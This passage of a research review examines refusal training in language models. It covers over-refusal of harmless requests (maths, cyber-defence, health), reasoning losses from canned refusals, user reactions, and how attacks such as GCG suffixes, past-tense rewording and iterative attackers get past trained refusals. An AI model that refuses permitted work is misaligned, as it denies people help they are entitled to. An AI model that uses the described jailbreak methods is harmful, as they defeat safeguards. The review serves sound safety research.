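Later training can also undo much of the over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested published checkpoints of Tülu 3 from each stage of its training. The model refused 45% of the plain harmless requests after supervised fine-tuning, but only 17% after preference training. Its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 100% to 96%. Zhang and colleagues credit harmless examples that Tülu's developers had included to contrast with harmful ones, although the training objective also changed at that stage.

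### Which harmless examples help

Xue and colleagues compared two kinds of utility data. One was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The other was only 248 examples, which paired the harm-removed prompts with helpful answers, so the model had to learn that the refusal triggers alone were no reason to refuse. These are the results for an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
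|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala (general requests) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
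| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

Replacing Alpaca with the matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of maths and database questions, while attack success rose by 2 to 7 percentage points. In this comparison, refusals never fell below their starting level, although Xue and colleagues write that their method achieved this. Llama 3 still refused more on all five tests than it had before safety training. Qwen2.5 returned to its starting level only on maths, where it refused nothing, and it refused 75% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, up from 6%.

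The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases. That probably doesn't explain the maths result, since the same search found no refusals before training.

It is still odd that 22,000 ordinary examples did not keep Xue and colleagues' model answering school maths. Bianchi and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, with many more safety examples, and their models kept answering general instructions. The refusals may have influenced Xue and colleagues' model far out of proportion to their number. If each training step drew equally from the harmful and harmless sets, for instance, each refusal example would have come up about 90 times as often as each Alpaca example.

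This would also give the matched set an advantage, because the model would see each of its 248 examples as often as each refusal. But a close match to the harmful prompts seems to matter in itself. When Xue and colleagues built the utility data from looser paraphrases of the matched prompts, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%. With the loosest paraphrases, they rose to 60.34%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. Those sets were presumably just as small, so repetition wouldn't explain the increase.

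Xue and colleagues suggest that the gains on database questions were large because words like "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous but have ordinary technical meanings. That can't explain the gains on school maths. Perhaps a model trained with Alpaca learns to answer anything that looks like Alpaca and refuse the rest. That strategy fails on matched examples because they look like the harmful prompts.

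How much matched data raises attack success also depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, Llama 3 refused no maths questions whichever utility data it had, so the collapse on maths was not inevitable. It still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with Alpaca and 57.09% with matched data. But with matched data, attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.22% to 25.33%, a much larger increase than in supervised training.

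### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Discovered prompts often have a recognisable style, such as a long role-play scenario, so the closest harmless match is a prompt in the same style with an innocent request. Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of utility data with WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts in the style of attacks. Their training did not use a canned refusal.

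Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on about 1,200 attack prompts, either those that had most often worked on the model ("hardest") or a random selection. In the mixed versions, one harmless attack-style prompt followed each harmful one.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Attack-style harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary requests only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
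| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse about a third of plain harmless prompts, in addition to refusing harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. Adding harmless prompts to the training data substantially reduced both kinds of over-refusal, but the model still refused more than it had before training. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern and ended up worse. Even after training on the mixed data, it refused 52% to 66% of the attack-style harmless prompts, compared with 14.3% before training.

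The mixed models refuse fewer harmless prompts but let more attacks through, so whether they are better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless call them "strictly better" trade-offs. On WildGuardMix, another set of attack prompts, the attack success rate for the 8-billion-parameter model began at 3.2% and ended at 2.9% with the hardest attacks and 4.4% with random ones, although the paper says attack success stayed well below its starting level on all three safety tests. Mixing therefore removed nearly all the protection in the first case and left the model more vulnerable than it was at the start in the second.

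The study didn't test mixing attacks with *ordinary* harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come simply from halving the share of attack prompts in the data. Xue and colleagues' paraphrase experiment is better evidence that the match between harmless requests and attacks matters.

### Reducing refusals without retraining

A developer can also change how the software picks the first few tokens of a reply. *Please refuse to answer me!* takes its title from a system prompt used in one such method, AdaCD. AdaCD computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without that system prompt. Tokens that become more likely with the prompt are associated with refusing.

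AdaCD then makes those tokens more or less likely. It pushes the model toward refusal if the model's first choice of token is the same with and without the instruction, and the model is nearly as confident without it. Otherwise, it pushes the model away from refusal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered average refusals of harmless requests from 32.6% to 16.6%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 99%.

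AdaCD relies on the model being less certain when it refuses a harmless request than when it refuses a harmful one. It might not work as well after training on a canned refusal. Kim and Kim found that a stock statement made models much more certain of their first token on XSTest's harmless questions, and AdaCD would treat that certainty as a sign of harm. This is a guess, because AdaCD's tests used ordinary chat models.

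### Refusals in commercial systems

Recent commercial models refuse very little of XSTest, but their over-refusal varies by subject. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Another company, Artificial Analysis, found that the system passed about 8% of its tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

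Separate classifiers caused at least some of these refusals. Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. It also reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but said its classifiers would still block some harmless uses because the model had become more capable at cyberattacks. A developer can correct refusals caused by classifiers without changing what the model has learned.

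OpenAI also says it combines trained refusals with safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers only disallowed requests, so it alone can't rule out a general increase in refusals. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses unnecessarily less often.

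A model can get better at refusing malicious requests while getting worse at accepting harmless ones. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

None of these results isolates the effect of training on a canned refusal. A refusal in a commercial system may come from the model or from a classifier, and the models differ in far more than the wording of their training replies. Low over-refusal in a commercial model is evidence that safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse harmless requests, but it leaves open whether training on a fixed sentence does.

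### When more refusals are worth it

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but real users send far more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A new round of safety training raises the refusal rate from 80% to 98% for the harmful requests and from 10% to 40% for the harmless ones that resemble them.

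| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 800 | 980 |
| Benign neighbours refused | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of these refusals that are correct | 29% | 11% |

After the training, the model gives 180 fewer harmful answers and refuses 6,000 more harmless requests, or about 33 for each harmful answer prevented. That could still be justified if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon that could kill many people, and the harmless users only had to look elsewhere. It would be hard to justify if the harmful answers were rude jokes, or if the refused users were asking urgent medical questions. Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer. Their example is refusing violent requests set in fiction, so that attackers can't get around the rules by claiming a request is for a novel.

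Persistent attackers can strengthen the case for strictness. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, will succeed at least once 89% of the time. With a 2% chance per attempt, that falls to 18%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and can reuse a prompt that works.

The strict model should also be compared with the best alternative, not only with the old model. If adding matched harmless examples gave refusal rates of 96% for harmful requests and 20% for benign neighbours, the strict model would stop only 20 more harmful answers than this alternative and refuse 4,000 more harmless requests, or 200 for each extra harmful answer stopped.

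If the training also made the model refuse half a percentage point more of the other 979,000 requests, that would add almost 4,900 refusals of harmless requests, nearly as many as the increase among the benign neighbours.

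## What else is lost in helpfulness

Training a model to give canned refusals can make it less helpful in three ways. The model may refuse a task it could safely do, such as a school maths problem. It may do other tasks worse than before. Or it may rightly decline a request but offer nothing useful instead. For example, someone who asks how to read a teenager's private messages may get "Sorry, I can't do that" when advice about parental controls would have helped.

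Standard tests often can't separate these losses or don't detect them. A maths score falls by the same amount whether the model refuses a problem or gets it wrong, and a safety test counts a refusal as a success even if the person learns nothing from it. Testing without the chat template can hide both refusals and worse answers, as it did with R2D2.

### Worse reasoning after safety training

The best evidence that safety training can make a model worse at its work comes from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. They trained all its weights on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies, going through the set five times and including no ordinary tasks.

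The researchers compared two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the model's reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal whose wording varies. In SafeChain, an existing data set, the model reasons at length about the request before it replies.

| Test | Before reasoning training | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
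|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 16.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 65.2% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average of the three | 40.8% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, the model solved 12 before DirectRefusal safety training and 4 after it. Its average score also fell below that of the ordinary chat model it had been before reasoning training.

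*SAVeR²* gives a formal definition of this loss:

Δ_r = J_r(θ) − J_r(θ_0)

Here J_r is reasoning performance, and θ_0 and θ are the model's weights before and after safety training. A negative Δ_r is a safety tax, meaning that reasoning performance fell after safety training. For s1.1-32B, Δ_r was −30.9 points with DirectRefusal and −7.1 points with SafeChain.

SafeChain reduced the model's performance less than DirectRefusal did, but it also made the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did, with harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful questions. SafeChain did even worse on another reasoning model, LIMO32B, whose GPQA score fell by 8 points while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by about 15 points but cut its rate of harmful answers to 1.2%.

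It isn't clear how much of the tax is a loss of ability, because Huang and colleagues counted correct answers and did not report how many problems the model refused. Unlike Jain and colleagues' model, it didn't refuse everything, since it still solved nearly half of MATH500, but it may have refused some problems.

The model may also have stopped reasoning too early. Every DirectRefusal example contains a single sentence of reasoning, and a model that reasoned this briefly on a hard maths problem would do badly even if it could still solve the problem with more reasoning. Counting the refusals and measuring the length of the reasoning would help separate these explanations.

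### A partial replication

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar loss in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. The two studies share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication. They trained the model on DirectRefusal and two data sets with longer reasoning, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. They also asked s1.1-7B to rewrite each safe reply and its reasoning in its own words, then trained a second version of the model on the rewritten text.

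| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Training on R1-ACT lowered the reasoning score nearly as much as training on DirectRefusal, even though R1-ACT's examples contain three steps of reasoning about the request. A lack of reasoning in the training data therefore can't be the whole cause of the drop.

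Rewriting the DirectRefusal replies recovered about 30 of the 39 points lost. The harmful questions stayed the same, so much of the loss must have come from the text of the replies. Xie and colleagues think the rewritten text does less damage because it is closer to what the model would naturally write. That is plausible, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports a good balance of safety and reasoning in models trained on safety data they generated themselves. But rewriting a fixed sentence 1,000 times probably also makes the replies longer and more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

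Over-refusal probably caused some of the lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues compared the model's answers to MATH500 problems before and after DirectRefusal training and found little wording in common. They attribute this to the model repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They had seen those phrases in its replies to XSTest and inferred that it also used them on the maths problems.

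Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600. A second experiment gave 29.0% for what appears to be the same 600-example setting, so the exact drop is uncertain. Ten examples were enough to raise the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, so a developer who trains on hundreds more may lose a lot of reasoning accuracy for a fairly small gain in safety.

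The researchers also repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B. The GPQA score fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, almost exactly as in the original study by Huang and colleagues. The MATH500 score fell only from 92.6% to 74.4%, whereas in the original study it fell to 48.8%. Both studies found a loss, but its size on a particular test is hard to predict.

### Why Kim and Kim found no difference

In *Refuse without Refusal*, the kind of refusal made almost no difference to general ability. Kim and Kim tested their models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and school maths. These are the average scores:

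| Reply used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 53.9% | 46.2% |
| Rationale only | 53.3% | 47.7% |
| Statement, then rationale | 54.1% | 47.1% |

Scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, differ more than the averages do. Training on rationales alone gave Llama its lowest score (46.5%, against 52.3% with both parts) but gave Mistral its highest (50.9%, against 43.6% with statements alone). Since the two models had opposite results, these differences are probably due to chance.

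Kim and Kim found that the wording of the refusal made little difference to these scores. This doesn't contradict the safety tax, because they compared three trained models with one another and not with the model before training. If safety training had lowered all three models' scores by ten points, the table would look the same.

Several other differences could explain why DirectRefusal did so much damage while Kim and Kim's stock statements did no more than their explanations:

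- **Reasoning.** Kim and Kim's models had no habit of long reasoning to lose. DirectRefusal replaced that habit with one sentence.
- **Data.** Refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's training examples and all of the examples in DirectRefusal.
- **Benchmarks.** Many of Kim and Kim's tests need only a short answer, whereas AIME problems usually take many steps.
- **Training method.** Kim and Kim used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

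Xie and colleagues also tried QLoRA. When they used it to train the model on the original DirectRefusal text, the model scored 58.0% on reasoning, but its scores on all three safety tests didn't change, so it had apparently learned nothing. When they used QLoRA with the rewritten text, the model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point. This result suggests that the trade-off between safety and reasoning, which Huang and colleagues had called seemingly "unavoidable", can be avoided.

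The proportion of refusals seems most likely to be the main cause, because a model trained only on refusals gets no practice at anything else. One could test this by mixing ordinary reasoning problems into DirectRefusal and measuring how much helpfulness is still lost.

### How people react to a flat refusal

Even when a model is right to decline, the wording of the refusal matters to the person who asked. A short refusal may not reveal whether the request broke a rule or was beyond the model's abilities. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with about 105 participants. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), participants often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than replies that informed or redirected them.

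*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 480 people rated scripted chatbot replies on seven-point scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. Each participant played someone with a harmless or malicious reason for asking. The five kinds of reply included a flat refusal ("I can't answer that") and *partial compliance*, which gives general information but no details someone could act on. The averages below come from the study's regression.

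| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and partial compliance raised it by about 2. Partial compliance raised satisfaction more for participants with a harmless motive (2.4 points) than for those with a malicious one (1.7).

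The transparency ratings measure participants' impressions rather than how open the replies were. The partial replies were deliberately vague and never told the user that anything was missing, yet participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. Participants also preferred full answers when they were playing a malicious role, but that preference doesn't justify giving such answers.

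The requests were also mild. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, which a model can easily discuss in general, safe terms. A request for bomb-making instructions leaves much less room for partial help. The participants were all in the United States, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in their roles.

Giving a reason for a refusal doesn't always make it more acceptable. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with pre-written answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were stock refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Some groups also saw a short reason for the refusals, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

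When people saw two refusals, adding a reason raised their satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The reasons were stock phrases, and people who saw four refusals read each phrase twice. Perhaps a canned explanation loses its value once people notice the repetition. These refusals were about uncertainty, so reactions to safety refusals could differ.

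Surveys like these record people's opinions of replies they had no real need for. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to study what users do after a refusal. A model's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses one request and answers another that is nearly identical. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal lowered that rate by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six cases showed no clear effect.

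This analysis treats all refusals alike, so it can't show whether a flat refusal drives away more people than an explained one. A user who leaves after a refusal may also have wanted something harmful, in which case their leaving doesn't count as a loss of helpfulness.

### People with a good reason to ask

More is lost when the person has a real and legitimate need. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests about analysing malware.

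The models refused 21.8% of requests in which users said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose.

Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers together with refusals, so their figures combine tasks the models declined with tasks they did badly. They identified refusals by searching for phrases. Newer models may behave differently, but the study shows that defenders can lose help because their work uses the same vocabulary as an attack.

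The evidence on health questions is thinner. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites a test of 250 neurosurgery exam questions in which one model declined 102 and another attempted them all, but notes that researchers have rarely measured refusals of questions from the public. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Claude 3 Haiku declined 3 of 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of 17 that did not. Three refusals are too few to establish a bias, because if they were spread at random among the 38 prompts, all three would fall in the first group about 16% of the time. In most of the refusals in that study, the model replied that it could not give medical advice.

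A cautious reply can also fail someone in danger. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious. The figure doesn't show how many of the replies were refusals. A fixed reply could at least include a crisis line, but a developer who uses the same reply for every harmful prompt would also send that crisis line to people who asked about counterfeit money.

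### The case for short, identical refusals

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people found refusals with a reason less frustrating and less disturbing than flat ones. Supporters of brief refusals can still argue that people don't want a lecture from a chatbot, and that a flat "I can't help with that" avoids one. There is some evidence that longer refusals do lecture. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to moralise even when they open with an apology. It may be better to give a reason without a moral judgement.

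Fang and colleagues' argument that a fixed reply reveals less to attackers is also reasonable, but they offered it to justify a design choice, not as a finding. To test it directly, researchers could show attackers either canned or explained refusals, then let them revise their prompts and try again.

Predictability has the least support as a benefit to users. People may learn what a fixed refusal means, but they can't predict when they will get it if harmless features of their requests trigger it. Refusals also didn't make a system seem more careful in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

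## Whether the refusal extends to attacks not seen in training

More refusals of harmless requests and less useful answers might be a fair price if the training also stopped attacks that the developer hasn't found yet. A developer who reports that a fix works could mean any of these:

- The model refuses the discovered prompts it trained on.
- The model refuses new prompts from the same attack method.
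- The model refuses the same harmful request in an unfamiliar form, for example spread over several messages.

Refusing only the training prompts gives little protection, because attackers can write new ones. Whether the model also refuses new prompts from the same attack method depends on how the tester generates them. The tester can use prompts made against the model before the refusal training, or run the attack again on the trained model. A model that passes the first test can still fail the second, which is harder because the search adapts to what the training changed.

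### How far R2D2's refusals carried

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B on 15 attacks and on plain harmful requests. R2D2 gave fewer harmful answers in every case, but the size of the improvement varied enormously. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Kind of attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in R2D2's training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Four other searches over tokens | 60.5–62.8% | 0–5.5% |
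| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Plain request, no attack | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Rewriting with tree search | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Mazeika and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that those attacks differ from GCG. That can't be the whole explanation, because human-written jailbreaks also differ from GCG suffixes, and R2D2 resisted most of them. It may matter more whether the attack keeps the request's original wording. Many human-written jailbreaks only add fixed text around the harmful request, whereas a second model can rewrite the request.

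The results on plain requests support this. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 1% of short, self-contained requests, but to 48% of requests that came with a passage of context. Zephyr's rates were 83% and 86%. Adding context was enough to get past much of R2D2's training, which fits the earlier evidence that short, bare commands had become a refusal trigger.

R2D2's weakness to rewritten prompts also doesn't depend much on the attacker tailoring them to R2D2. Tree-search prompts developed against a different model still succeeded on R2D2 54.3% of the time.

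Llama 2 7B Chat showed nearly the opposite pattern. The two kinds of rewriting each succeeded against it only 9.3% of the time, while GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but resistance to one family of attacks is poor evidence of resistance to another.

### Closing one gap with a canned refusal

Putting a request into the past tense changes its form very little. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests this way, with up to 20 attempts at each. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. Against R2D2, the success rate rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 21% to 56% with Llama-3 70B as the judge. The exact rates depend too much on the judge to be very informative, but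 the increase was large with both.

The same study shows how a newer model can resist a known attack but remain vulnerable to a new one. GCG suffixes made against another model succeeded for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording the requests in the past tense succeeded for 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

To try to close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with "Sorry, I can't help with that", and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data. The conversation counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

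| Refusals in training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

Training on a canned refusal was enough to stop an attack that had succeeded against the original model three times out of four. However, the model also refused more harmless requests, and this over-refusal rose steadily with the share of refusals in the training data.

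Unlike in Bianchi and colleagues' study, the number of refusals stayed fixed here, and over-refusal still rose tenfold from the smallest share to the largest. The models trained on more ordinary conversations probably also trained for more steps, so the comparison isn't perfect.

The experiment tested new harmful requests in the same past-tense form used in training. It shows that the refusal extends to new prompts from the same method, but not whether it extends to other rewordings, such as the future-tense versions that had succeeded against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo for 25% of requests. The harmless test requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the fine-tuned models may have refused harmless questions about history even more often than the table suggests.

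### A vague definition of harm or weak enforcement

The past-tense failures have two possible explanations. The model may have learned a poor definition of harm, in which a question about the past counts as harmless. Or it may have an adequate definition but fail to enforce it when a prompt looks unfamiliar. Better training examples might fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

When a model complies with a real harmful request, the cause may be a poor definition of harm or poor enforcement of that definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, isolated enforcement by replacing harm with the unambiguous rule that the model must never output the word "purple". If a model trained on this rule breaks it, the cause is poor enforcement.

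Researchers used DPO to train three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to avoid the word "purple". They trained on some 2,800 questions that invite the word, with answers that avoided it as the preferred replies. On new questions without an attack, all three models avoided the word every time. With GCG suffixes added, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

The researchers next added 10 of these suffixes to half of the training prompts and trained the models further. They ran two tests:

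| Suffixes used in the test | How often the three models avoided "purple" |
|---|---|
| 10 new suffixes, made against the earlier version | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Suffixes made against the retrained version | 8.7%, 0%, 7.7% |

A developer who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The retraining made attacks harder to find. For one of the models, the search took a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps. That might deter some attackers, but it didn't protect the model from one willing to keep searching.

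The purple test is harsher than a real one in some respects. A model fails if it says a single word, and the search only had to make the reply begin with that word, whereas a useful harmful answer has to continue for several sentences. The attackers also had full access to the models' weights, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. The training used only 10 suffixes and never updated them. R2D2 updated its pool of 180 attack prompts as the model changed, and GCG succeeded only 5.5% of the time when it searched against the finished model. But Kim and colleagues lengthened the suffixes and the search as the models became harder to break, and R2D2 might have done worse against an attacker who did the same.

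The models also learned to answer without the word "purple" rather than to refuse, so the experiment is about fine-tuning in general, not canned refusals specifically. A simple program that checks each reply for "purple" would enforce the rule perfectly, but it is hard to get a model to follow the rule for every possible prompt.

Automated tests can miss weaknesses that people find. Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that human testers, using several messages, often got past defences that had scored well against automated attacks.

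### Whether more varied attack prompts help

If a model learns to refuse whatever its training prompts have in common, more varied prompts should give it fewer misleading patterns to learn. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2b-it separately on 1,024 prompts from each of six automated attackers, using refusals the model had written itself. They ran every attacker against every fine-tuned model. The table shows how often three of the attackers got a harmful reply. The few-shot attacker imitates a handful of example prompts, and the diverse attacker is Lee and colleagues' complete method.

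| Source of training prompts | Few-shot attacker | First stage of the diverse attacker | Diverse attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Few-shot attacker | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| Diverse attacker | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Only the prompts from the diverse attacker made much difference, which suggests that prompts need to be both varied and effective. The few-shot prompts were varied, but most had never worked, so the model was learning to refuse requests it already handled safely. The prompts from standard reinforcement learning had worked but were almost identical.

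The evidence of transfer to other attackers is weaker than Lee and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that their model is robust to other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. One of those attackers never succeeded against the original model. Another, which had nearly identical prompts, failed completely against all the fine-tuned models. A third is the first stage of their own method. The clearest sign of transfer is therefore the few-shot attacker's drop from 18.3% to 1.7%. But all the attackers were built on the same small language model and drew on the same two public collections of harmful prompts, so their attacks may have been fairly alike.

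A newer experiment tests transfer to attacks that differ more. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the attack prompts. One version was trained on prompts from an existing attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request in response to refusals. The other was trained on prompts from a new attacker that had seen no example jailbreaks and was rewarded for getting harmful answers that still matched the original request. Most of the replies used for training were refusals written by the model itself, and the data included ordinary requests.

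The researchers scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). Across five families of attack, training on the new attacker's prompts lowered the average score by 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Training on the existing attack's prompts lowered it by 29%, with the largest improvement against that same attack. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of discovered prompts affects how far the protection extends.

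Training helped less against some attacks than the averages suggest. On one of the two test sets, the model trained on the new attacker's prompts refused 11% of the attacks that adapt to refusals, the same share as before training. Its score on them improved only because its harmful answers became less convincing or specific. On the same test set, requests translated into less common languages became more successful, and their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

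The protected model also refused many harmless requests. It answered all 100 ordinary instructions in one test but only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, and 8% of those about safe contexts such as games. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional and role-play requests is a strength, since so many jailbreaks use them. But these refusals make the transfer result harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to refuse fiction will resist many different attacks without getting any better at recognising harm. Putting harmless requests into the same five attack formats would show how much of the 43% came from this.

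### Repeated rounds of discovery and retraining

Recent studies of repeated rounds of training show what tends to happen to the failures that remain after one round, though they don't use a canned refusal.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of attack and retraining on a model that already had strong safety training. Their attacker's success rate fell from 73% at the start to 7% by the end. After each search, they retrained the original model on the successful prompts, because training the latest version again might have made it forget what it had learned earlier. Another safety-trained model wrote the refusals.

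Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of successful attack strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language (24%) and hypothetical questions (22%) were the most common. These are shares of the successes, so they don't show that technical attacks became more effective. They do suggest that a developer who stopped after one round would have fixed the most obvious problem and left others in place. Wang and colleagues also trained on XSTest to limit over-refusal, so XSTest can no longer provide an independent check on over-refusal.

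Markasserithodi and colleagues report that their average score had fallen by 43% after one round and by 76% after three, with each round lowering it by less than the one before.

*ReSI* tested repeated rounds on four current models. It trained them against three sources of attack, then tested them on a different one, an adaptive attack that unfolds over several messages. The table includes A3, an existing fine-tuning method that pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones.

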